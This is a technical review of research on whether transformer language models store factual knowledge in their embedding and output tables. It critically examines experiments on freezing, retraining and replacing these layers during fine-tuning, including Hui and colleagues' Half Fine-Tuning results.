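Statistics of this kind can complete a name. Once a model has produced "Buenos" as the start of Argentina's capital, they are enough to supply "Aires". They are less useful after "New", which could lead to "York" or "Delhi". They can't supply the first word of an answer to "The capital of France is", because the current token is "is" whatever the country. If a prompt ended with "France", the path could favour "Paris", but it would favour it just as much if the question were about the French currency.

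Trained models may not rely on the embedding and output tables alone, even for pairs of adjacent tokens. *Bigram Subnetworks* describes small sets of parameters, in some cases less than 0.2% of a model, that are enough to make basic predictions of the next token from the current one. These parameters are mostly in the first MLP layer, which in many cases sharply changes the hidden state from representing the current token to pointing towards likely next tokens.

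### Word frequency

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found a simple kind of knowledge, word frequency, at the output end of BERT and GPT-2. Just before the output table, both models add a fixed vector to the hidden state. The dot product of this vector with a token's row in the table adds a constant bonus to that token's score. In GPT-2 small, the bonus tends to be larger for tokens that are more common in the training text, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

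Removing the vector made rare words more probable and common words less probable. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the model's average predictions with actual word frequencies, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions, so bigger models must handle frequency mostly by other means. Llama 2 has no such vector in its final normalisation step.

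Further training GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers also changed the bonuses. Their correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while their correlation with word frequency in the original text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

Information can be read from the vector, and removing the vector changes the output, which is evidence that the model also uses that information. Word frequency can affect scores on factual quizzes. A model with little information about where someone was born will lean towards London, the more common word, over Ljubljana, and will often be right.

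### Categories among the rows

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for categories such as "animal" in the output table of Gemma-2B. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. Using 70% of a category's words, they looked for a vector whose dot product is about the same with every member's row and near zero with other rows.

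They then tested the vectors for nouns on the remaining 30% of the words. On a scale where 1 means membership and 0 means none, these held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the rows among the tokens, the held-out words also dropped to about 0. The table therefore groups words by meaning. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were much the same.

Adding a category vector to a hidden state shifts the scores of a whole group of tokens together. The vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 points on average. The balance between mammals and reptiles shifted by only −0.06 on average, although individual pairs varied by more than a point. These changes depend only on the output matrix's rows and are the same for every prompt, so they don't show that the model's body uses such vectors.

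Park and colleagues also report that the hierarchy appears as right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" is roughly perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Two online posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Park and colleagues had run controls for this, and the right angles disappeared when they paired a category with a random parent. After shuffling, however, the right angles disappeared only if they drew a separate sample of words for each category. Whether or not those controls are enough, the finding that held-out words line up with their category doesn't depend on the right angles.

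Word statistics can account for much of this structure. Nava and Wyart (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They prove that static embeddings trained on such text separate broad groups first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They find the same order in Word2Vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's output rows. Their co-occurrence model, which contains no transformer, also reproduces the approximate right angles. The output rows therefore seem to hold the same kind of information as static embeddings, which also reflect geography.

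Category structure in the output layer could help a model produce the right type of answer to a factual question. If the preceding layers add a "city" vector to the hidden state, the scores of all city names rise. This narrows the choice but doesn't identify Paris as the capital of France.

### Particular facts

Park and colleagues' method can't go much further towards individual facts because, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports, it works only for single-token words. It can't test whether a model places Babe Ruth among baseball players, for example. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes can predict an answer's row in the output matrix from the subject's hidden state, but this doesn't show which of the two vectors contains the fact.

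A direct test, which is not among the experiments above, would remove from the row for "Paris" in a large trained model only what links it to France. If the model could then no longer name the capital of France but could still name the host of the 2024 Olympics, the row would have held part of the fact that Paris is France's capital.

An answer's row could also hold only a limited amount of information. "Paris" is the capital of one country, but "physicist" is the right answer for thousands of people. For the LM head to store those facts, the row for "physicist" would need to identify all of those people. A row in Llama 2-7B could hold about 8,200 bits, which is enough to pick out only several hundred people from a million. The design in which Ravfogel and colleagues put all the facts in the output table avoids this problem because each answer belongs to only one subject and one relation.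 In real data, many people share an occupation, language or nationality, so the body or the input table must hold most of those facts.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't output

Even if the body holds the facts, a poor readout might keep some of them out of the answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) with what a probe could find inside them. It used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess.

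For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had a language model mark each answer as right or wrong. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. They computed some scores from the model's output, such as the probability that the model produces the answer or calls it true when asked. The other score came from a linear probe that read the model's hidden state after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer.

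The probe beat every output-based score for every model and kind of question. Its average lead over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

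The probe reads the hidden state after the answer is already in the input, and recognising a right answer can be easier than producing it. Its results therefore don't establish that the body retrieves these facts and the LM head fails to read them out. The body may be able to connect "Volvo Buses" with the B58 when both names are present, yet fail to retrieve the company from the question alone. In that case, the final hidden state before the answer would not contain the company's name, and a better LM head wouldn't help.

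The output-based scores support the same conclusion. Asking the model whether a proposed answer was true worked better than scoring the answer by the model's probability of generating it, and in Llama this closed much of the gap to the probe. Because the reply "True" comes through the same LM head, the head can express some of this knowledge when the prompt supplies a candidate answer.

Gekhman and colleagues' results show that closed-book scores understate what a model encodes. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. To find out whether the LM head causes this gap, researchers would need to apply a probe just before the model starts its answer and check whether the probe can identify the correct answer at that point.

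### When one table does both jobs

Much of this evidence comes from models with tied weights, including GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, which use the same table for input and output. The table in which Park and colleagues found categories in Gemma is therefore also its input table. LLaMA-3-8B has a separate output table, so its similar results are more informative about the LM head.

Tying also restricts the direct path. When e and u are the same row, "Barack" raises the score of "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" raises that of "Barack", apart from normalisation. A token also tends to match its own row best, so the direct path favours repeating it. The body has to correct for both effects, so the tables of a tied model store even pair statistics poorly.

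In *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of using separate tables for the embedding and output layers. They trained 12-layer multilingual models similar to BERT, then discarded the output table and trained the rest on language tasks. Using separate tables added 92 million parameters during the initial training but raised the average score only from 62.3 to 62.7.

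Making the output table wider had a larger effect. With input rows of 128 numbers, the average score was 56.6 when output rows also had 128 numbers, 60.2 when they had 768 and 61.8 when they had 3,072. Chung and colleagues removed the output table before testing, so all three models were the same size, and the gain must have come from what the rest of the model had learned rather than from anything stored in the table. They found that a large output table keeps the last layers from specialising too much in predicting missing words.

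However, these scores are weak evidence about factual recall, because the question-answering tasks supplied a passage that contained the answer. The tasks therefore did not measure whether a wider output table led the body to store more knowledge.

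## Does freezing the embedding and output layers during fine-tuning harm factual question answering?

In one experiment by Hui and colleagues, Llama 2-7B answered fewer closed-book questions correctly when it was fine-tuned with the embedding and output layers frozen than when both were trained. They took the drop as a sign that these layers hold information "highly relevant to world knowledge". But freezing the layers can't remove any facts stored in them, so the drop is poor evidence about where facts are stored.

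### Training half of each layer

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It often makes the model worse at things it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hui and colleagues propose Half Fine-Tuning, which limits this forgetting by freezing half of the parameters in the model's body.

Each layer of Llama 2 has four attention matrices and three MLP matrices. The method freezes two of the attention matrices, chosen at random. Because three is odd, it freezes two MLP matrices in half of the layers and one in the other half. It also freezes one of each layer's two small sets of normalisation weights. If training has several rounds, the method makes a new random choice for each round. The percentages in the published paper count only the transformer layers, not the token embeddings and LM head, which stay trainable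 throughout. A "50%" run therefore trains half of the weights in the transformer layers and all of the weights in both the embeddings and the LM head.

The idea came from a pilot experiment called Half-Reset, in which Hui and colleagues returned half of the chat model's body to its original weights. The average score on three closed-book tests rose from 5.7 to 13.7, compared with 22.9 for the original model. They reasoned that if resetting half of the body recovers some of the lost performance, freezing that half during fine-tuning might prevent some of the loss.

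### The run with frozen tables

To test Half Fine-Tuning, Hui and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B for two passes over Tülu V2, a large mixture of instructions and replies written by people, generated by language models, or taken from conversations that users had shared. In one run they also froze the embedding and output tables. This left slightly fewer parameters to train, so they added two control runs in which they trained both tables and either 38.9% or 61.1% of the body.

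| Llama 2-7B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.9 | 40.2 | 15.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.2 | 26.4 | 14.5 |
| Half of the body and both tables trained | 6.2 | 32.8 | 15.4 |
| Half of the body trained, both tables frozen | 3.2 | 24.1 | 13.7 |
| 38.9% of the body and both tables trained | 6.3 | 24.0 | 14.1 |
| 61.1% of the body and both tables trained | 6.6 | 31.3 | 16.1 |

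Freezing the embedding and output layers during Half Fine-Tuning cut the Natural Questions score by about half and lowered TriviaQA by 8.7 points and HotpotQA by 1.7. The average of the three scores fell from 18.1 to 13.7, slightly below the 14.7 of full fine-tuning, which canceled the advantage of Half Fine-Tuning.

Freezing the tables hardly changed the model's other abilities. Hui and colleagues include factual knowledge among their "general abilities" and test it with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model scored 51.4 with frozen tables and 50.8 with trained ones, compared with 41.6 for the original model. Across all six general tests, which also cover reasoning, coding and other languages, it averaged 42.7 with frozen tables and 42.9 with trained ones. So the model learned about as much from Tülu V2 either way, and freezing made a difference largely on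 closed-book questions.

Hui and colleagues call their explanation a "preliminary conjecture" and conclude from it that updating both the embedding and output layers during fine-tuning is crucial.

### The preprint has the labels the wrong way round

The April 2024 preprint by Hui and colleagues gives the same scores with the row labels swapped, so it appears to show that freezing the tables raises the TriviaQA score from 24.1 to 32.8. The version published at ACL in July 2025 corrects the labels, and a parameter count confirms the correction.

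The preprint gives each run's trainable share of the whole model, tables included: 51.9% for the run that scored 32.8 and 48.0% for the run that scored 24.1. The body has 6,476 million of the model's 6,738 million parameters and the tables have the other 262 million, so half of the body is 3,238 million. The two possible shares are therefore

with trained tables: (3,238 + 262) / 6,738 ≈ 51.9%

with frozen tables: 3,238 / 6,738 ≈ 48.05%

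The run that scored 32.8 must be the one in which the embedding and output tables were trained. The preprint's appendix supports this, since it describes the matching run in a second experiment as the one "without updating" the two tables.

### How much of the drop comes from the tables?

On TriviaQA, the 38.9% control had trainable tables and scored 24.0, almost the same as the run with frozen tables. Trainable tables therefore probably aren't what keeps the score up.

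The control's low TriviaQA score is odd. Hui and colleagues report that closed-book scores tend to fall as they train more of the body, so the control, which trains less of it than the 50% run, should score at least as well. It did on Natural Questions, but it scored 8.8 points lower on TriviaQA. Evidently, something other than freezing the embedding and output layers can lower the TriviaQA score by nearly nine points.

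The Natural Questions results support the conjecture better. The three runs with trained tables and a partly frozen body all scored between 6.2 and 6.6, while the run with frozen tables scored 3.2. But that gap is only three questions in a hundred, and even with the tables trained, fine-tuning lowered the score by more than twice as much, from 12.9 to 6.2.

In an appendix, Hui and colleagues repeated the default run with five random seeds, each of which froze a different selection of matrices. Scores ranged from 31.9 to 33.4 on TriviaQA, 5.9 to 6.4 on Natural Questions and 14.9 to 15.6 on HotpotQA. The run with frozen tables scored below all three ranges, so an unlucky choice of matrices in the default set-up would probably not explain the difference. But they report only one run with frozen tables and one at 38.9%, which isn't enough to tell how much scores vary in those set-ups.

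Scores also change with ordinary training settings. When Hui and colleagues halved the learning rate in full fine-tuning, the TriviaQA score fell from 26.4 to 22.7 while the Natural Questions score rose from 3.2 to 4.9. The scores moved in opposite directions even though both tests measure the same kind of knowledge, and the changes were fairly close in size to the differences at issue.

Even if freezing caused the entire drop, the result doesn't show whether the embedding table or the output table matters, because Hui and colleagues froze both together. Llama 2's tables are separate, so they could have frozen one at a time.

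### A frozen table can't forget

Freezing the token embeddings and LM head during fine-tuning leaves them identical to those in the original Llama 2-7B, so any facts they hold are still there. The original model scored 40.2 on TriviaQA and the fine-tuned model scored 24.1. The 16-point drop must therefore come from changes in the rest of the model or from the way the test was run.

Hui and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models their questions in a chat format, with markers for the user's and the model's turns, but gave the original model plain text. This difference may explain some of the gap between the original model's score of 40.2 and every fine-tuned model's score. It doesn't affect comparisons among the fine-tuned models.

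The conjecture also fits poorly with the reasoning behind Half Fine-Tuning, which is that freezing parameters protects the knowledge in them. If the embedding and output layers held many of the facts being tested, freezing them should have helped.

New facts stored in the trained tables during fine-tuning are an unlikely source of the difference, because all the fine-tuned models in the comparison scored well below the original. For such facts to explain the result and support the conjecture, Tülu V2 would have to contain answers to many TriviaQA questions, and the model would have to store them in its tables.

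The Half-Reset results also suggest a role for the body, because the method raised closed-book scores without changing the embedding or output table. Scores rose from 7.2 to 10.9 on Natural Questions and from 6.6 to 9.0 on HotpotQA. As with TriviaQA, part of the gain may come from a return to short answers.

The method worked less well on a model they had fine-tuned themselves. Resetting half the body of the Tülu-trained Llama 2-7B raised its Natural Questions score from 3.2 to 7.3 but left its TriviaQA score at 26.4. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, likewise found that undoing up to 90% of fine-tuning's changes did not harm closed-book accuracy and sometimes improved it.

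Another experiment in the same paper shows the problem with inferring where knowledge is stored from the effects of freezing. The query and key matrices, two of the four attention matrices, decide which earlier positions a token takes information from. Hui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with those two always frozen, instead of choosing attention matrices at random. MMLU fell from 58.2 to 40.1, while TriviaQA fell only from 59.4 to 57.9. By the conjecture's reasoning, the query and key matrices would hold much of the knowledge that MMLU tests and almost none of what TriviaQA tests. Hui and colleagues instead take the result to mean that a balanced choice of frozen matrices keeps the model's structure consistent, which could also explain the results for the embedding and output tables.

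### What the LoRA baseline adds

LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources, freezes each original matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two much thinner matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. As a comparison, Hui and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on Tülu V2 with LoRA, and it scored 12.7 on Natural Questions, 36.2 on TriviaQA and 17.8 on HotpotQA. The Natural Questions and HotpotQA scores are about the same as the original model's or higher.

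If LoRA left the embedding and output tables unchanged, this is a clear case of good factual recall after fine-tuning with both tables frozen. According to the appendix, LoRA freezes the initial weights and adds trainable matrices to each layer, so both tables probably kept their original values. This isn't certain, because the list of training settings doesn't specify which matrices LoRA was applied to, and LoRA software can also be set to modify the tables.

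Three related methods that also add small trainable parts to a frozen model scored between 37.5 and 43.2 on TriviaQA. Updates to the embedding and output layers are unlikely to explain all three results.

LoRA also changed the model less. Its average on the six general tests was 38.0, compared with 42.9 for Half Fine-Tuning and 34.4 for the original model. LoRA may have scored well on the closed-book tests because it changed the body less. If so, its scores would still be evidence against the claim that updating the tables is crucial, but not against the narrower claim that the tables need updating when the body changes a lot.

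### Lost facts or longer answers?

All three closed-book tests use exact match, which penalises wordy answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the damage from fine-tuning comes from this penalty. After LoRA training on medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while its accuracy on the non-medical part of MMLU rose from 64.8 to 65.5.

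They then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had not. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the same cases. Some of the remaining failures were plainly wrong answers, so fine-tuning did more than change the model's style. But the model could still produce most of the missing facts.

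Hui and colleagues found the same broad pattern of lower exact-match scores and steady MMLU scores. This comparison is only suggestive, because MMLU covers different facts from TriviaQA and recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it. A better check would be to give both of their models the same TriviaQA questions as multiple choice, or to rescore the existing replies less strictly.

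Their other results show how much answer style can affect these scores. When they trained the chat model on eight unrelated tasks, Half Fine-Tuning raised its TriviaQA score from 3.3 to 38.9, compared with 23.9 for full fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter chat model, trained the same way, reached 50.6, up from the 24.0 they measured for the original model of that size. Since scores can change by 35 points without any new trivia in the training data, answer style could easily account for a nine-point difference.

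Freezing the LM head could affect when answers end, even though both models in the freezing comparison learned from the same replies. A model stops when a special end token gets the highest score, and training can make stopping more likely by adjusting that token's row in the LM head. When the LM head is frozen, the body has to learn when to stop. If it learned this less well, some correct answers would run on and fail the exact-match test. Hui and colleagues don't report reply lengths, which would show whether this happened.

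### Other ways freezing could hurt

A mismatch between the body and the tables could also lower the score, even if the tables lost no facts. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states that reach the LM head. Training adjusts a trainable LM head along with them, but if the head is frozen, the body has to fit its new hidden states to the old rows, with feedback only from text like that in Tülu V2. A wrong answer to an obscure quiz question might then become more probable than the right one, and nothing in the training data would correct the error.

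Aguilar (2026) argues in *What Should We Freeze?* that frozen weights may stop working properly when training elsewhere changes their inputs. This applies directly to the LM head, whose inputs come from earlier layers. No layer precedes the token embeddings, so a mismatch there would have to come from early layers changing how they use the embeddings.

Nobody has tested this explanation on Hui and colleagues' models, and some evidence counts against it. Half-Reset creates a mismatch by combining the chat model's tables with a body that is half chat model and half original, yet closed-book scores rose. The 38.9% control had trainable tables and did just as badly on TriviaQA. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) reports that models' recall of facts learned in fine-tuning followed much the same pattern with the fine-tuned output table as with the original one.

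Freezing the embedding and output layers may also push more of the change into the body of the model. Suppose fine-tuning has to make certain words more likely, such as those that open a helpful reply. A trainable LM head can make part of this change by adjusting its rows for those words. If the head is frozen, the body has to make the whole change and may overwrite more of the facts it stores. If so, the lost facts were in the body, and training the embedding and output layers helps preserve them because the body then changes less.

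Both explanations could easily be tested. One could test the mismatch by putting the original embedding and output layers back into the model that had trained them, and seeing whether its TriviaQA score falls. One could test whether freezing those layers forces the rest of the model to change more by measuring how far its weights moved in each run. Hui and colleagues measured this for full fine-tuning and Half Fine-Tuning in another experiment, but not for the run with frozen embedding and output layers.

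### Eight tasks in a row

Hui and colleagues base their conjecture on a second experiment as well. They trained the chat version of Llama 2-7B on TRACE, a benchmark from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, in which a model learns eight tasks one after another. Write Sₜ,ᵢ for the score on task i after training on task t. The two measures after the eighth task are

overall performance = (S₈,₁ + S₈,₂ + … + S₈,₈) / 8

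backward transfer = [(S₈,₁ − S₁,₁) + … + (S₈,₇ − S₇,₇)] / 8

Overall performance is the average final score across tasks. Backward transfer is each task's final score minus its score just after the model learned it, so a negative number means forgetting.

Freezing the embedding and output tables reduced forgetting, improving backward transfer from −5.6% in the default run to −2.2%, compared with −10.2% for full fine-tuning. But the model also learned less, and its overall performance fell from 51.3 to 46.1, about the same as full fine-tuning (45.7). The two controls with trained tables had the same backward transfer as the default run and overall scores of 49.6 and 49.9.

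The scores just after each task show where the learning fell short.

| Task | Tables frozen | Tables trained | Trained, 38.9% of body | Trained, 61.1% of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE (opinions in Chinese text) | 50.1 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 45.3 |
| FOMC (central bank statements) | 69.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 37.5 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| Py150 (code completion) | 51.2 | 57.4 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
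| ScienceQA (science questions) | 58.1 | 87.4 | 85.7 | 88.2 |
| NumGLUE-cm (arithmetic) | 33.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 30.9 |
| NumGLUE-ds (arithmetic) | 45.8 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| 20Minuten (German news) | 40.6 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 40.8 |

Hui and colleagues cite ScienceQA in support of their conjecture. By the end of training, the model with frozen tables scored 56.2 on it, compared with 75.3 for the default model. This gap accounts for nearly half of the difference in overall performance. The controls rule out the number of trainable parameters as the cause of the gap on ScienceQA, but not on TriviaQA.

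The ScienceQA result, though, reflects learning, not retention of earlier knowledge. The score was already low right after training on the task, and it then fell by only 1.9 points. The default model lost 12.1 points but still finished far ahead. ScienceQA also doesn't require the model to recall names, because TRACE scores only the letter of the chosen answer, as *SAE-FD* (2026) explains.

Freezing the tables also hurt meeting summaries, code completion and one of the two arithmetic tasks, compared with each of the three runs with trained tables. A summary draws on a text in the prompt, and arithmetic needs few stored facts, so this pattern suggests a general handicap in learning some kinds of task more than it suggests missing world knowledge.

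Fixed tables may not always have this effect. When Hui and colleagues trained the chat model on the same sequence with LoRA, it scored 45.7 on meeting summaries and 58.6 on code completion just after learning them, much like the models with trained tables. But it reached only 66.1 on ScienceQA, and by the end of the eighth task it had forgotten nearly everything, with an overall score of 6.4. If LoRA again left the tables fixed, a model can learn at least some of these tasks well without changing them.

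The two freezing experiments gave different results. On Tülu V2, the model with frozen embedding and output tables learned general skills normally but did worse on questions the original model could answer. On TRACE, the model with frozen tables learned several tasks poorly but kept more of what it had learned. A closed-book test of that TRACE model would help to compare the two experiments, but Hui and colleagues report such scores only for the models whose tables they trained and for the LoRA runs.

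## What do other experiments that freeze, retrain or replace these layers show?

Other researchers have frozen, retrained or replaced the embedding table and the LM head for practical reasons, such as saving memory, limiting forgetting or adapting a model to a new language. Their experiments suggest that a model can keep old facts and learn new ones while its embedding table stays fixed. There is much less evidence about the LM head, and many of the tests don't require the model to recall facts.

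As with Hui and colleagues' scores, what each experiment shows depends on whether it measures how well the model keeps old facts, how well it learns new ones, or how its way of answering changes.

### Training both tables throughout

*LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a fine-tuning method that always trains the embedding and output layers but only a few of the layers between them at a time. In the main runs on Llama 2-7B, the method picks two of the 32 layers in between at random, trains them for a number of steps, and then picks again.

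The idea came from LoRA runs on GPT-2 and Llama 2-7B, in which the weights of the embedding layer or the LM head often had a norm (overall size) hundreds of times that of the layers in between. Pan and colleagues took this as a sign of how much each layer matters in training. But their formula averages the size of the weights, not of the changes to them, so a layer could get a high value without changing.

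Llama 2-7B scored 45.9 on MMLU before it was fine-tuned on 52,000 conversations generated by GPT-4. It scored 46.2 after training with LISA, 45.5 with LoRA and 45.7 with full fine-tuning. The gap between LISA and LoRA is about 100 of the 14,079 questions. The three methods therefore did about equally well at preserving the knowledge MMLU tests, but MMLU doesn't test unprompted recall.

LISA had a clearer lead on MT-Bench, a test of chat replies, scoring 4.94 against 4.75 for full fine-tuning and 4.45 for LoRA. Partly because LISA did well in the writing and humanities categories, Pan and colleagues suggest that it is better at memorisation. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions in eight categories, and writing well is weak evidence of factual recall. These results also don't isolate the effect of training the embedding and output tables, which would take a run with the same choice of layers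 and both tables frozen.

### Old facts that disappear and come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model has lost the facts it stops producing. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

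Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model from that point on half of the old questions, and it then answered nearly all of the other half correctly. When they did the same at the end of the new training, it still got 96% right. The biographies were random, so the retraining questions could hardly reveal the other answers. The model must have kept the facts and lost only the ability to apply them to the questions, a loss the researchers call spurious forgetting.

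Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions in which each stage of training changed the weights. Learning to answer questions changed most parts of the model in nearly the same directions as the original training, but it changed the input embeddings in different directions. They infer that the input embeddings help adapt the model to a task. This indirect evidence suggests another reason why training the tables could raise a closed-book score without adding or preserving any facts.

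The remedy was to freeze the input embeddings and the lowest transformer layers while the model learned about the new people. With seven layers frozen, final accuracy on the old questions was 44%, compared with 11% when nothing was frozen. The model still learned 99.9% of the new answers, and it must have stored them outside the input embeddings, which did not change.

Zheng and colleagues then tried the method on existing models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned 10,000 question-and-answer facts from the ZSRE dataset in ten rounds, and Pythia-410M learned a set of new concepts, also in ten rounds. The scores, taken after the last round, are averages over all ten rounds, so they reflect both learning and retention.

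| Frozen along with the input table | Llama 3, facts | Pythia, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen, table trained | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| Lowest layer, after round 1 | 70.9 | 37.0 |
| Lowest 2 layers, after round 1 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Lowest 3 layers, after round 1 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| Lowest 3 layers, from the start | 53.8 | 33.7 |
| Lowest 6 layers, from the start | 51.5 | 30.3 |

Zheng and colleagues kept the input table fixed in every run with frozen layers, yet scores rose when they froze one or two layers and fell when they froze many. A fixed input table is therefore not much of an obstacle to learning facts, at least after one round of training, but freezing too much of the body is.

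Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TRACE, the eight-task sequence that Hui and colleagues' model learned poorly with both tables frozen. Its final average score was 47.4 with everything trainable and 53.2 with the input table and the lowest three layers frozen. The LM head was trainable in both runs, so the poor learning in Hui and colleagues' run may have come from freezing the LM head rather than the embeddings. However, the two experiments used different models and settings, and only runs that freeze one table at a time could confirm this.

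### How training can hide a fact

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how training on new facts can hide old ones without erasing them. Their simplest model is an associative memory in which each fact has a key

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, for instance because similar sentences state the facts, and e is specific to one fact. The keys of any two facts have a dot product of about α. Training on new facts therefore moves the hidden state h of every old fact at roughly the same rate,

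dh/dt = −α δ

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers are all of one kind, this shared movement raises their scores for every question.

Suppose a model is asked about an old fact and gives the right answer, "Dublin", a score of 9, "Oslo" 7 and "Boston" 6. If the shift adds 4 to "Boston" because it is common among the new answers, "Boston" now scores 10 and the model outputs it. "Dublin" still scores higher than "Oslo", so the model has kept the information that separated them.

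In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although the model was being trained only on new facts. Subtracting the shared part of the change in the scores removed the collapse and left a slow decline, which Palit and colleagues attribute to changes specific to each fact.

They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts, and its recall of 422 facts it had known before dropped. They then removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix in the body, leaving the embedding and output tables as they were. This restored most of the lost recall, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

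So most of that loss came from changes to the body. This doesn't prove that the body held the facts, because a shift in the hidden states could just as well block access to facts held in a table. But it shows that a model can lose and regain much of its factual recall without any change to the tables in between. Something similar may have happened in Hui and colleagues' models, whose closed-book scores rose when half of the body was restored to its earlier weights.

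### Learning new facts with LoRA

Continued pretraining means training a finished model on more ordinary text, often to update its knowledge. If a model can learn as much this way with its embedding and output tables fixed as it can when all its weights are trainable, new facts don't have to go into those tables.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares full training of Gemma-3-1B with LoRA on its attention and MLP matrices. The test, Daily Oracle, has true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from before and after a cutoff date. The smallest LoRA corrections did slightly worse than full training on both groups of questions, while larger ones matched it or did slightly better.

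LoRA's placement suggests that it changed only the body of the model. If so, training the body alone added about as much new knowledge as training the whole model, even though the embedding table holds a large share of the parameters in such a small Gemma model. The questions test recognition, though, so a difference in free recall could have gone unnoticed.

*Collaboratively adding new knowledge to an LLM* (2024) describes a dispute over an earlier comparison, which found that LoRA learns less new knowledge than full fine-tuning but keeps more of the old. Critics replied that the LoRA runs should also have trained the token embeddings and LM head, so that the model could adjust to a different kind of text. This may improve learning, but adjusting to which words are common in a specialised text, and how they are used, is different from storing facts.

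### New embeddings for an old body

Replacing a table could be a much better test than freezing it. Suppose a researcher discards the token embeddings of an English model, freezes the body and learns new embeddings from French text that never names the capital of Australia. If the model can then complete "La capitale de l'Australie est" with "Canberra", the fact must have survived in the parts of the model that the researcher kept.

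A failure would be harder to interpret, because the fact might have been in the old table, or it might still be in the body but the new row for "Australie" fails to trigger it.

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) did the first half of this experiment in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. They trained BERT on English, froze its body and used Wikipedia text to learn new token embeddings for each of 14 other languages. Separately, they fine-tuned the body on an English task with the English embeddings frozen. Finally, they swapped in another language's embeddings and tested the model on the same task in that language.

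One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over 15 languages, the models got 67.8% right, compared with 71.1% for similar models trained on English and the other language together. Letting the models also learn new position embeddings and adding noise during fine-tuning raised the average to 70.0%. These results suggest that much of what a body trained on English learns also works in other languages.

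Neither this task nor their question-answering test requires stored facts. The question-answering test asks the model to find the answer in a paragraph it is given. Even a closed-book test would be ambiguous, because Wikipedia in French or German states many of the same facts as Wikipedia in English, and the new embeddings could have learned them from there. To rule this out, the text used to train the new embeddings would need to leave out the facts on the test.

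Replacing the embeddings can also fail for reasons unrelated to facts. According to *Embedding structure matters* (2023), the same procedure works badly for XLM-R, a model trained on many languages at once. With a frozen body and new embeddings learned from random starting values, XLM-R did much worse than the unmodified model in every experiment. The paper's partial explanation is that the embeddings for different languages, or at least different scripts, lie in different regions of XLM-R's embedding space, and training doesn't move the randomly initialized rows into the region the body was trained to use.

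### Resetting the embeddings again and again

In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a body that adapts more easily to new embeddings. While training RoBERTa on English, they replaced all the token embeddings with random numbers every 1,000 updates but never reset the body. The model had to relearn its embeddings more than a hundred times over 125,000 updates.

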